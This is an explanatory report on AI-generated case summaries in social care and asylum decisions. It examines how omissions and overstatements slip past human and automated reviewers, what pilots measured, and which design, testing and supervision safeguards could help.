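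Councils that use AI summaries usually keep the underlying file, so managers have an independent source to check against, as the Allegheny screeners had with the call, but only if they open it. A practitioner can check a summary against her memory of the visit, whereas a manager who sees no reason to open the school's entry has nothing to check it against. Where a case management system logs who opens each document, a council could compare what managers read before and after it introduced summaries, and find out whether they still read the entries that the summaries leave out.

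## Which errors a human check catches

A reader can see an overstated claim in the summary and question it, but can find an omission only by remembering the conversation or checking the source record. *For the record* similarly suggests that omissions in medical notes may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing.

In an experiment reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), however, physicians who reviewed text containing planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. People may therefore be no worse at recognising a missing fact than a false one if they look in the right place, but an omission gives a manager less reason to look.

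Some omissions leave clues in the remaining text. To create test cases, Fox and colleagues tried to delete facts from clinical notes and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every mention of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because a mention remained or the note no longer read naturally. If a summary of Ellie's file omitted the bruise but kept "the school doubted both explanations", a manager would ask what needed explaining. But only one entry in the file mentions the bruise, so a summary can easily omit it without a noticeable gap.

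### What each reviewer can detect

Suppose a tool summarises the visit in month 11, and that Ellie also told the worker she doesn't like Tuesdays. The summary leaves out this remark and her silence, turns one argument into a history of abuse, and invents the remark about her mother being in bed. Three reviewers would have different ways of finding these errors:

| Error | Worker who made the visit | Her manager, that week | Worker who inherits the case a year later |
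|---|---|---|---|
| Ellie's silence is missing | May remember it | Can ask the worker what she saw | Needs the first worker's own notes |
| The remark about Tuesdays is missing | May remember it, or find it in the transcript | Needs the transcript | Needs the transcript, if anyone kept it |
| One argument has become "a history" | Knows what the family said | Can ask the worker or open the police notification | Can open the police notification |
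| The remark about the mother is invented | Knows that Ellie never said it | Can ask the worker or search the transcript | May be unable to rule it out |

The worker who made the visit has the best chance of catching any error, including inventions like the false suicidal ideation. People who were present can also restore details that a tool left out. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians with complex cases and more legal scrutiny spent more effort restoring missing or misplaced details.

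Memory is an imperfect check, though, and these tools remove the handwritten notes that used to support it. A practitioner quoted in Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* liked not having to think so much about taking notes. That probably improved the conversation, but handwritten notes would have given the practitioner a second record to compare with the draft. Another practitioner described fact-checking a summary to "make sure that there isn't anything kind of added in". This is a natural way to check a text, but it doesn't find what the tool has left out.

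A manager can catch some false claims because they conflict with what she already knows. In a study of three commercial AI scribes, Fox and colleagues found that two had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Similarly, a social work manager who knew that a conversation took place by phone could reject a description of the kitchen without checking another record. A social worker quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* had seen wrong names and talk about a cat left on a child's file. Errors like these are visible on the page, so reports of errors in colleagues' records probably overrepresent them.

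The worker who takes over the case may have no colleague to ask and no transcript to read. In Newcastle City Council's version of Magic Notes, staff can copy or download both the transcript and the summary into the case management system. If the first worker saves only the summary, the next one has nothing to compare it with unless the council keeps the transcript somewhere else. A false claim is then much harder to detect, even though it appears in the summary. The new worker could search the file for Ellie's remark about her mother and find nothing, but she would also find nothing if the remark were genuine and the summary were its only record. She does have the advantage of meeting the family without a settled view of them, and she may see for herself that Ellie falls silent.

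### How many errors get through

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference in access could matter. A manager receives 20 summaries, each with one error. Ten omit a safeguarding concern. She opens the source record for 20% of these and finds the concern in 90% of the records she opens, so the number of omissions that pass is:

**10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 8.2**

The other ten overstate a risk. Because the claim is in front of her, she checks it in 70% of cases, and she recognises the error in 90% of those:

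**10 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 3.7**

The manager recognises omissions and overstatements equally well once she opens the record, so the whole gap comes from how often she opens it. If she recognised every omission in the records she opened, 8.0 omissions would still get past her, but if she kept her 90% success rate and opened 60% of the records, only 4.6 would.

If a second reviewer who misses omissions at the same rate also checks the summaries, and the two checks are independent, 6.7 summaries that omit a concern will pass (8.2 × 0.82). If both reviewers fail on the same files, the number stays at 8.2. Even with full independence, it would take five reviewers in total to reduce it to 3.7, the number of overstatements that pass a single reviewer.

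Two real reviewers would probably fall between these extremes, because they start from the same summary. If each opens the source record only when the summary worries her, both will skip the records behind the same reassuring summaries. The 20% figure may also be too high for reassuring summaries. If the manager opens the record for only 5% of them, about 9.6 of the ten omissions will pass.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of software for finding omissions in AI-written hospital summaries, two clinicians independently assessed the ten most likely omissions that the software found in each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.84. A second reviewer can therefore notice something the first dismissed, and the two may still disagree about whether it belonged in the summary.

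### Two minutes or an hour

Social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews described very different checks. In the CELCIS webinar, Bruff said some went through the text line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others spent two minutes reading for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. CASCAIDr says some staff spent an hour on a careful check, and Parker writes that some spent hours.

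A two-minute check is too short for a worker to read the full transcript. An hour's conversation at 150 words a minute produces about 9,000 words, which would take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In two minutes she can read about 500 words, roughly the length of a one-page summary, so she can find an omission only if she remembers what is missing.

A longer check doesn't necessarily find omissions. The workers who went line by line wanted everything in the text to reflect their experience of talking to the child. Checking each line will expose false statements, but to find omissions systematically, a reviewer has to start from the conversation and check whether each important point is in the summary. A line-by-line check can miss Ellie's remark about Tuesdays because the summary leaves it out.

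Checking times vary partly because people disagree about how risky the tools are. According to CASCAIDr, some practitioners and managers saw "loads and loads of risks", while others saw light-touch AI whose main risk was someone forgetting to press record. People with the second view have little reason to spend an hour checking. Parker finds it unclear how much review the documents need or how well current reviews work.

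Human review can greatly reduce errors when it takes place. *For the record* cites research in which it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft. However, speech-recognition errors often leave an odd word on the page, so the reduction is probably better evidence that reviewers catch visible mistakes than that they notice when a fluent summary has left out a concern.

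### What the Swindon pilot measured

Swindon's trial of Magic Notes in adult social care produced some of the most widely quoted time savings. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports that 19 social workers and one support officer used the tool in 184 meetings between April and July 2024. The average time to write up a Care Act assessment fell from four hours to one and a half, and the conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35. The council put the overall reduction in administrative time at 63%, almost exactly the fall in writing-up time (62.5%). The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) still quotes the pilot, but gives the shorter conversation as 30 minutes.

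The new writing-up time probably includes some checking, because a worker has to correct an assessment before submitting it. The council's announcement gives no separate figure for checking time and no measure of accuracy. Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care* describes the evaluation as baseline studies of time savings and surveys of practitioners. A survey can show whether staff trust the assessments, but not whether the assessments are complete.

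If none of the 1.5 hours went on careful checking, adding an hour for it would bring the total to 2.5 hours, still 37.5% less than the original four. On Swindon's figures, then, a council could check thoroughly and keep much of the time saving. Workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews who checked line by line reported no saving, so the result may not hold for shorter documents or for workers who already wrote quickly.

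A reviewer who compares the summary with the recording will not find a concern that nobody had time to raise, and this may be a risk in Swindon's shorter conversations. At the webinar, Morgan said staff had told him that taking notes by hand used up 30% to 40% of the time in some complex meetings. If that applied to Swindon's assessments, ending handwritten notes would save at most 36 of the 90 minutes, leaving at least 19 minutes of the reduction unexplained. Better preparation could account for those minutes, or people may have had less time to talk.

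Beam, the company that makes Magic Notes, commissioned a second evaluation from two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, covering Swindon, Barnet and Camden. Community Care reports that the researchers analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff and interviewed 11 of them. Staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5 on average, but some interviewees described inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions, and said edits could take a long time because the tool was slow to process them. One said that when colleagues had used it in meetings about several clients, it had not captured everything, and editing had not recovered the missing information. These accounts show that practitioners notice both kinds of error, but not how many errors they miss.

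Other councils emphasise time savings. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners saved around 11 hours a week and submitted assessments and reports 65% faster. The evidence in medicine has a similar gap. *From authoring to editing* points out that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review, and finds that published studies of AI scribes establish neither.

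The quality of the check depends partly on how a council uses the saved time. One manager told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they wanted to find out whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. A team that fills the saved hours with visits may have no time left to open transcripts. Parker argues that councils should protect some of the saved time for review and include checking whenever they calculate costs and benefits.

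### Whether handwritten notes are any better

Supporters of these tools can reply that people also leave things out and exaggerate. A social worker writing up four visits at the end of the day will forget things, and her view of a family will affect what she records. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI captured information they "might otherwise forget". The four South Korean social workers in *Making Visible, Making Invisible* said their tool showed them information they had missed during interviews. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as a stretched social worker's notes.

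Medical notes written by clinicians can also omit facts and overstate certainty. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omission as particularly common in existing intensive-care records. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common problem, but clinicians also recorded uncertain statements as certain. One clinician recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

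That audit's standard was demanding, because a good short note can properly leave out much of what people said. The same team's companion study, *One note in three* (2026), found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of AI notes. The two studies used different tests, so their figures shouldn't be compared and do not show that clinicians make three times as many errors as the software.

The measured error rate can depend as much on who checks the notes as on who wrote them. *One note in three* cites a supplier's study that compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. A council that used the stricter method on AI records and the looser one on handwritten records could make the tool look about four times as error-prone as an equally accurate worker.

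Handwritten and AI-generated records also differ in how easily someone can correct them later. If a worker forgets Ellie's remark about Tuesdays and nobody recorded the visit, the remark is lost. If an AI tool transcribed the visit, a later reviewer may be able to recover the remark, provided the council keeps the transcript and gives her access. But a worker writing her own note can include the silence that a microphone missed, and may realise why it matters as she writes.

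A fair comparison would use finished records, because raw AI drafts don't enter the file and most families don't get notes written with unlimited time. Researchers could record a set of visits, with the families' consent, and randomly assign workers to write their own notes or edit an AI draft, all with their normal caseloads. An observer at each visit would note what the recording misses. Before seeing any notes, a panel would use the recording and the observer's account to list the facts that matter for the decision.

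At least two assessors who don't know how each record was produced would then count omissions and overstatements separately and rate the harm each could cause. The researchers would time the whole job, including checks and corrections, and repeat the count after a manager's review to see which errors remained. They could also ask other managers to decide what to do using only the record, and compare those decisions with those the panel would make from the full evidence.

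A University of Oxford study of AI summaries in general practice runs from May 2026 to June 2028. Groups of GPs and patients will review recordings of consultations and compare the AI summaries with the GPs' own notes. In social care, a similar panel could include parents and adults who were in care as children. They may notice missing facts that professionals would not think to look for.

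## Safeguards in the design and testing of the tools

To check a summary, a manager must first find the right passage in the source record. Developers can shorten that search by showing where in the record each claim came from. This mostly helps with overstatements, so a tool also needs features that check for concerns missing from the summary.

### Tracing a claim to its source

A source link connects each claim in the summary to the passage it is based on. If "There is a history of domestic abuse in the household" had a link to the police notification, the manager could click it and see that there was a single visit and no offence. A fabrication, such as Ellie's remark about her mother being in bed, would have either no link or a link to a passage that doesn't support it.

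If the 40-word summary of Ellie's file also had links, the manager could open every one, find each claim accurate, and still not know about the bruise, because a fact the summary omits has no link. Working links could even make her more confident that she has checked the file.

Developers could also make the links work in reverse, so that the tool displays the source record and shades every passage the summary used. The bruise and the silence would then stay unshaded. In a file of 200 entries, 190 might be unshaded, so shading would work better for one conversation than for a whole case history.

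Links can also mislead. If a conference report repeats the phrase "a history of domestic abuse", a link to that report will seem to confirm it, so the tool should link to the earliest record of an event. Software can easily check that a linked passage exists, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

Some evidence from asylum casework suggests that people want links to the source. In 2024 the UK Home Office piloted a tool that summarised asylum interviews without giving references to the transcript. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that some caseworkers said this was why the tool saved them little time. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. These comments are about speed and do not show how many errors links would help people catch.

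Disclosures need more protection than a link provides. If Ellie says she doesn't like Tuesdays, the tool can copy her exact words instead of writing that she "expressed anxiety about her routine". An ordinary program can then check that the quoted words appear in the transcript, without another model. The quotation should include the question Ellie was answering, because a "yes" means little without it.

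Quoting a child's words prevents a paraphrase from making them firmer or softer. It doesn't correct speech-recognition errors, and when someone speaks through an interpreter, the quoted words are the interpreter's. The model still chooses what to quote, so it will leave out a remark that it doesn't recognise as a possible disclosure.

Separate fields for the speaker, date and certainty of a claim deal with the small losses of wording that make a risk look worse, because an empty field is obvious. Here is how the police visit and the grandmother's allegation might look:

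| Field | Police visit | Drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Argument at the home | Stepfather drinks every night |
| Speaker or author | Police | Grandmother, to the school |
| Date of event | Date of the visit | Not stated |
| Basis | Officers attended | Grandmother's account only |
| Outcome | No offence found | Not stated |

Models can probably produce such fields easily. Tan and colleagues found that even GPT-4 consistently followed instructions to write social-work reports in fixed formats. Filling the fields correctly is harder, because a model may give the date of the note instead of the date of the event, or guess who spoke when two people talked at once. The model needs to be able to enter "not stated". The safest entry for certainty is the source's own wording, such as "might be struggling", since a score out of five would add another judgement by the model.

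### Making the tool look for concerns

A council can require the tool to report on a fixed list of safeguarding topics, such as injuries, fear of someone at home and control of money, even if nobody mentioned them. A missing topic then appears in the draft as a statement that someone can check. If the draft says "Injuries: not discussed" and the worker remembers Ellie mentioning a sore arm, she has a good chance of noticing the error. If nobody did discuss injuries, her manager knows to ask about them.

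The set answers need to distinguish between "not discussed", "asked about, no concern raised" and "unclear". The wording of the instructions may affect how well a model does this. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) compares several ways of instructing a model whose evidence is incomplete, including one that makes "Unknown" the default answer. A council could run the same kind of comparison on its own topics.

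A fixed list does not help with a concern that fits none of its topics, and Ellie's silence would be hard to place under any heading. Workers will also soon stop reading a long list if 17 of its 20 topics are marked "not discussed" after every visit.

A separate search for concerns is more flexible. Before writing the summary, the tool goes through the source record and lists every passage that might be a safeguarding concern, with no length limit. Any listed concern that the summary leaves out stays on a second page for the reviewer, who can then still see the bruise even if three mentions of a tidy home take up the space in the summary.

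Medical evidence suggests that models are good at this kind of listing. Fox and colleagues had a model extract facts from consultations without seeing the notes, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts that the consultations' human writers had written down. That figure excludes three of the 30 extractions, which failed a quality check. The consultations were also invented, and their writers had no reason to bury facts as deeply as they might be buried in a real file.

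The model should receive the list in addition to the source record, never instead of it, because omissions rose when Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from a list of facts alone.

The search will also return far too much unless the council defines what matters. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the importance of the same medical details, the models' agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.66 with written grading rules, although the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of details. A council's rules would have to cover weak signs that matter together, such as the bruise and the silence.

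### Why a second model misses omissions

Another option is to have a second model compare the summary with its source and flag problems. This should catch both omissions and overstatements, but models have proved much worse at noticing missing text than added text.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The scores below combine how much of the missing material a model found with how many of its answers were right (the F1 score, out of 100):

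| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

A simple program could do this task perfectly. When the researchers added lines instead of removing them, three models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. The added lines came from *Harry Potter*, which must have made them easy to spot, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between finding added lines and finding missing ones.

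Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one part of a text to another, because a deleted line leaves nothing for attention to pick out. To test this, they put a marker wherever they had removed something, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3. A required topic list works in a similar way, because it marks each place where a concern might have been.

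The models also tended to do worse when less was missing, which suggests they could miss the omission of a single crucial fact from a summary. Case summaries are even harder to check because they reword and shorten everything, so the checker has to decide whether the meaning has been preserved.

All 14 models are now old. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists the same leading models and no newer results. Current models may well do better at finding deleted lines, but Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in August 2026 on a task much closer to checking a case summary.

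Researchers built 500 pairs of medical notes. The notes in each pair differed by one error, which was an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. A model then read the transcript and judged each note. Across eight versions of the check, it ranked the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered statements, but only 50% to 63% for omissions, where chance is 50%. Two of the versions gave a similar result with a Gemini model as the judge.

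In practice, a checker sees one note and has no perfect copy to compare it with. Fox and colleagues got usable results only by changing the task from "Is anything missing?" to a list of facts from the transcript, each of which the model looked for in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
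| Open question, score out of 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List of facts, checked in one long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The open-question rows show the best version of each format. The method with separate steps cost about 45 US cents a note and identified the missing fact. The single prompt cost under 5 cents but gave only a score, so a reviewer would have to search for the problem herself.

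Suppose a council runs the single prompt on 1,000 summaries, 100 of which omit a serious concern. At the rates in the table, it would flag 37 of those 100 and 56 of the other 900. The remaining 907 would pass, including 63 that omit a serious concern. A pass would lower the chance of a serious omission only from 10% to about 7%. If the tool displayed a green tick on those 907 summaries, reviewers would probably be far more reassured than this reduction justifies.

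People are not necessarily better than automated checks at catching omissions. In the planted-error experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. But a model and a person may miss different things, so a weak automated check could still be useful if the reviewer knows how weak it is.

The results also changed when the researchers moved from constructed notes to 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a known omission, but also 44.2% of those that reviewers had cleared. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the reviewers had missed. After the researchers reset the threshold on the real notes, these figures fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works for Composo, whose production checker was among those tested. The team also chose the flagging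 rules for the two successful methods after seeing some results. A council should treat these rates as a guide to what might work, and measure them again on its own summaries.

Both successful methods failed almost completely when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. In a social-care assessment, the tool might drop a bruise from the section on risks but mention it in a paragraph about school, where a busy manager may never look. Checking each section separately might catch this, but Fox and colleagues did not test that.

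Listing facts in separate steps also made the checker worse at spotting added or altered statements, because a summary can include every fact on the list and still contain an invented risk. A council that uses this method for omissions needs another check for overstatements and fabrications.

### Keeping the recording

All of these checks need a source record to compare the summary with. Keeping the audio or transcript helps with both kinds of error, especially for reviewers who were not at the conversation. If a council deletes the recording after four weeks, a conference chair who reads the report in week six has nothing to check it against. The retention period should therefore last at least until the people who will base decisions on the summary have had a chance to check it, within the limits of data-protection law.

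Audio is a better record than a transcript, which contains any speech-recognition errors. Audio is slow to search, but a time-stamped link lets a reviewer listen to just the relevant 20 seconds. Workers may also be able to amend the transcript, as System C allows, which is useful for correcting a misheard name. The council should keep the original transcript as well, or later reviewers will be comparing the summary with edited text.

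Councils would also benefit from keeping the model's first draft, the instructions it received and the model version. Investigators in the Victorian case had no record of what the worker had typed. With the draft, a council could tell whether an error came from the tool or from the person who edited the draft.

Keeping recordings of children and families has drawbacks. The recordings are highly sensitive, and a mother who knows that the council will keep a recording of her for months may say less. Recordings also don't help unless someone listens to them.

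### A test with planted concerns

A council can test its own tool by planting known concerns in realistic files and counting how many reach the summary. The usual obstacle to testing is the lack of an answer key. Jeni Tennison, who chairs an advisory panel on responsible AI for the UK's Government Digital Service, wrote that evaluating language models is especially hard when public bodies lack examples of questions answered well (*Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, 2026). A council that plants the concerns itself already knows which ones the summary should contain.

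Experienced practitioners would write fictional files with the repetition, gaps and odd formatting of real ones. They would include facts that a tool might exaggerate as well as concerns it might drop:

| Planted in the file | What to vary | Omission | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bruise with two conflicting explanations | Near the start, middle or end | The bruise or the conflict is missing | Someone caused the bruise |
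| "I don't like Tuesdays" | The child's words or a worker's paraphrase | The remark is missing | Ellie disclosed abuse |
| A police visit that found no offence | One entry, or copies in three reports | The visit or its outcome is missing | A history of domestic abuse |
| Depression, with recovery five years ago | The recovery beside the diagnosis or in a later entry | The recovery is missing | The mother suffers from depression |

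Some files should contain no serious concern, to show how often the tool invents one. For a transcription tool, actors could perform the conversations with background noise, different accents and people talking over each other, so that the test covers speech recognition too.

Before anyone sees a summary, two practitioners should grade the severity of each planted item and agree on what would count as an error. In *One note in three*, the companion study by Fox and colleagues, the share of AI notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on how strict the reviewers' standard was. The council should then report omissions and overstatements separately at each level of severity, because an average could obscure one omitted disclosure among dozens of harmless errors.

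A small test can easily give false comfort. If a tool keeps every one of *n* planted concerns, the highest omission rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result (at 95% confidence) is roughly:

**3 ÷ n**

If a tool omits none of the 30 concerns in a test, its true omission rate could still be as high as about 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, the council would need to test around 300 different concerns and again find no omissions. Running the same 30 files ten times would not be equivalent. Councils that use the same tool could share the work of writing the files.

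In the next stage, the council would measure what reviewers do. One group of managers would decide on half the files with the AI summary and the full record, and on the other half with the record alone. A second group would have the halves swapped. The council would count the warranted enquiries that managers failed to start and the unnecessary ones they did start. It could also run the test with source links or a concern search switched off, to see whether those features change any decisions. If a feature doesn't change decisions, it may not be worth paying for, even if managers like it.

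The council should repeat the counts whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions, and run the old and new versions on the same files. A new version might keep the same number of concerns as the old one but omit different ones, so the council needs to compare individual results as well as totals.

Some test files should be kept secret from the supplier and from anyone who adjusts the instructions. Fox and colleagues used software to improve the instructions for one of their checkers. The selected version was 5.2 percentage points better than the original on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points worse on unseen notes. Planted tests cannot fully replace real cases, as the change in results on commercial notes showed. A council should therefore also compare a random sample of live summaries with their recordings.

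### What the Home Office measured

The Home Office's asylum pilot shows how much a government evaluation can leave open. The tool used a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The pilot had two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 in each. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

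In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office did not separate the two kinds of error or grade their severity, so the 9% could consist mostly of trivial slips or of omitted accounts of torture. It also did not publish how the specialists checked the summaries. If they mainly looked for false statements, they may have missed some omissions.

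Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, or 32%, which implies that the review normally took about 72 minutes. They recorded their own times, and the Home Office did not report how long specialists spent checking the summaries. If checking took more than 23 minutes per summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved.

In the survey after the first phase, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information they received, even though the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries. The survey had only 26 responses, so this is probably about six people. Most respondents (77%) said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office discarded the survey from the second phase because only six people replied.

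The Home Office measured the quality of decisions, but the results support only limited conclusions. Staff reviewed a selection of decisions from both groups using Calibre, its quality-assurance system. A similar proportion passed in each group, and none of the reasons for failure appeared to involve the tool. The published evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed, so readers cannot tell how small a difference the comparison could have detected.

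More importantly, the reviewers examined decisions made after the known faulty summaries had been removed. The comparison gives some reassurance about summaries that have passed a specialist's check, but it cannot show how a caseworker responds to one that leaves out part of a claimant's account. A test with planted omissions would show this. Interviewees said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

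According to the evaluation, the pilot was too small to test fully for different outcomes between groups of claimants. In *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), the campaign organisation Open Rights Group warned of extra risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation for people whose first language is not English. A more basic objection, in a legal opinion reported on the immigration-law website EIN, is that the asylum tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just organising the evidence.

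The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. An MP had asked how the department would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, and the minister Alex Norris replied in *Asylum* (2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He also mentioned regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, but not a specialist check of each summary before use. Without that check, about one summary in 11 would reach a caseworker with a fault that specialists would have caught, if the error rate were the same as in the pilot.

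If caseworkers do read everything, they have a good chance of finding an omission, but a 32% saving on reviewing transcripts is then harder to explain. Some of the saving could be genuine, since the summary helps people return to a case they have already read. Norris said the department was still setting out its evaluation and feedback arrangements, modelled on those for its policy-search tool, which has an inbox where staff can report errors. Caseworkers can report only the errors they notice, so an inbox is likely to receive more reports of false statements than of omissions. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation by the office of the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, which could compare a random sample of live summaries with their transcripts.

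## Safeguards in supervision, guidance and law

Even a well-tested tool will leave out some concerns, so councils also need working practices that catch omissions before anyone acts on the summary. Nobody appears to have tested such practices on social workers who read AI summaries. The four practices below are proposals, supported at best by indirect evidence.

### Practices that could stop an error before a decision

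The easiest safeguard is for the practitioner to write down her main concerns before she opens the draft summary. After the visit in month 11, Ellie's worker might type that Ellie went quiet when her stepfather came in, that she doesn't like Tuesdays, and that nobody has explained the bruise. She then looks for each point in the summary. This gives her a list to check instead of the open question "Is anything missing?" The same change helped the automated checkers tested by Fox and colleagues. Her list also puts Ellie's silence on file. The British Association of Social Workers' advice to keep taking notes would have a similar effect.

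If the list took three minutes per meeting, Swindon's 184 pilot meetings would have added about nine hours of work, or less than half an hour for each of the 20 staff. But the list can contain only what the worker noticed, and it is little use for checking a summary of old files.

A council could also require anyone taking a high-risk decision to open the source record first. That rule should cover decisions to do nothing as well as obviously high-risk ones such as court applications. An omission may do more damage when it leads a manager to close a case, because nobody may look at the file again for months. *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), from the SSSC, the regulator of Scotland's social-care workforce, comes close to such a rule by telling workers never to use AI as their only source of information when supporting people.

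The call screeners in Allegheny County provide some indirect support, since they did not follow many scores that were too low when they had other information about the family. But they used that information routinely, whereas a manager who is only following a rule may just scroll through the file. A system log would show that she opened the school's entry but not whether she read it.

Managers can also compare a random sample of finished records with their sources. If 5% of a council's summaries omit a serious concern, a sample of 10 has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 60 has a 95% chance:

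**1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95**

Reading the transcript of an hour's conversation takes 36 minutes, so 60 comparisons would take 36 hours. That is too much for one team manager but manageable for a whole council over a few months. If managers pick the files that worry them, they will mostly check summaries that make a family look dangerous, so the sample should be random, perhaps with extra cases that the council closed without further action. Sampling can show that a tool or a team has a problem, but usually too late to help the families in the sample.

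The last practice is to correct errors that have already spread. Suppose the council corrects "a history of domestic abuse" in Ellie's assessment. The school's report and the conference minutes still contain the claim, and a later summary of the whole file may repeat it. The council needs to record who received each document and send them the correction. It should also attach the correction to the original entry, so that people and software find the two together, and regenerate any summary based on the uncorrected text. No trial has tested this practice either, but data-protection law requires part of it.

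### What national guidance asks for

The main document for England is *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, which the Department for Education published jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November 2026. It is mainly for councils, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. It comes with a quick guide for practitioners.

The guidance is non-statutory. Councils must follow statutory guidance unless they have a good reason not to, but they have no equivalent duty to follow this document. An inspector or a court could still ask why a council had ignored it.

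According to the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, the guidance gives practical advice and sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The government hopes it will reduce differences between councils. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said it keeps practitioners and their judgement central, and that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use".

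The announcement discusses time savings at length but does not mention omissions from summaries. A worker could read a draft only for false statements and believe she was exercising professional oversight. Each council's procedure therefore needs to specify when staff must return to the source record, which will depend on the tool and on how long the council keeps recordings.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published on 29 September, is for adult care providers, such as care homes. It says that if a provider uses AI in care planning, a member of care staff must review the plan to make sure it is accurate. It also warns that there is limited evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised plans.

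The reviewer should check for omissions as well as accuracy. A plan for the woman whose son keeps her bank card could describe her meals and medication perfectly but leave out her money. The same page describes AI sensors as having "the capability to think independently", which is unhelpful for staff who are supposed to question a machine's output.

The two departments expect to add resources to the November guidance. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) describes work by the Social Care Institute for Excellence that should inform future guidance. The health department funds this work, which aims to spot new uses and risks early. Lacey drew on one-to-one interviews and a group session with technology suppliers, sector partners and councils in July and August 2026. Lacey does not list people who receive care as a separate group, although they may be the first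 to recognise a false claim about themselves.

### Whether the worker or the employer should be responsible

Professional standards apply whether or not the guidance is statutory. Procedures Online, a template procedure for adult services, applies Social Work England's existing accountability standard to the use of AI. Social Work England regulates the profession and can act against a social worker's registration.

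Social Work England, the regulator, commissioned two pieces of research in spring 2025. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, its summary of that research, acknowledges that it is not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's creators are accountable for what the software produces. Many respondents held that social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their case recordings, a view also found in the literature. The summary says employers should buy tools responsibly, set rigorous policies, check the quality of outputs and supervise how the tools are used.

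In Scotland, the SSSC tells individual workers, "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* focuses on the service, stating that using AI does not reduce a service's responsibility for the decisions it makes. These positions are compatible, but they suggest different answers when a family asks who should have noticed that a summary left out a bruise.

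There are good arguments for holding the worker responsible. She usually has the best chance of catching an error. Holding her responsible also gives the family a named person to question. If workers could blame the supplier for whatever the tool wrote, some would probably approve drafts without reading them.

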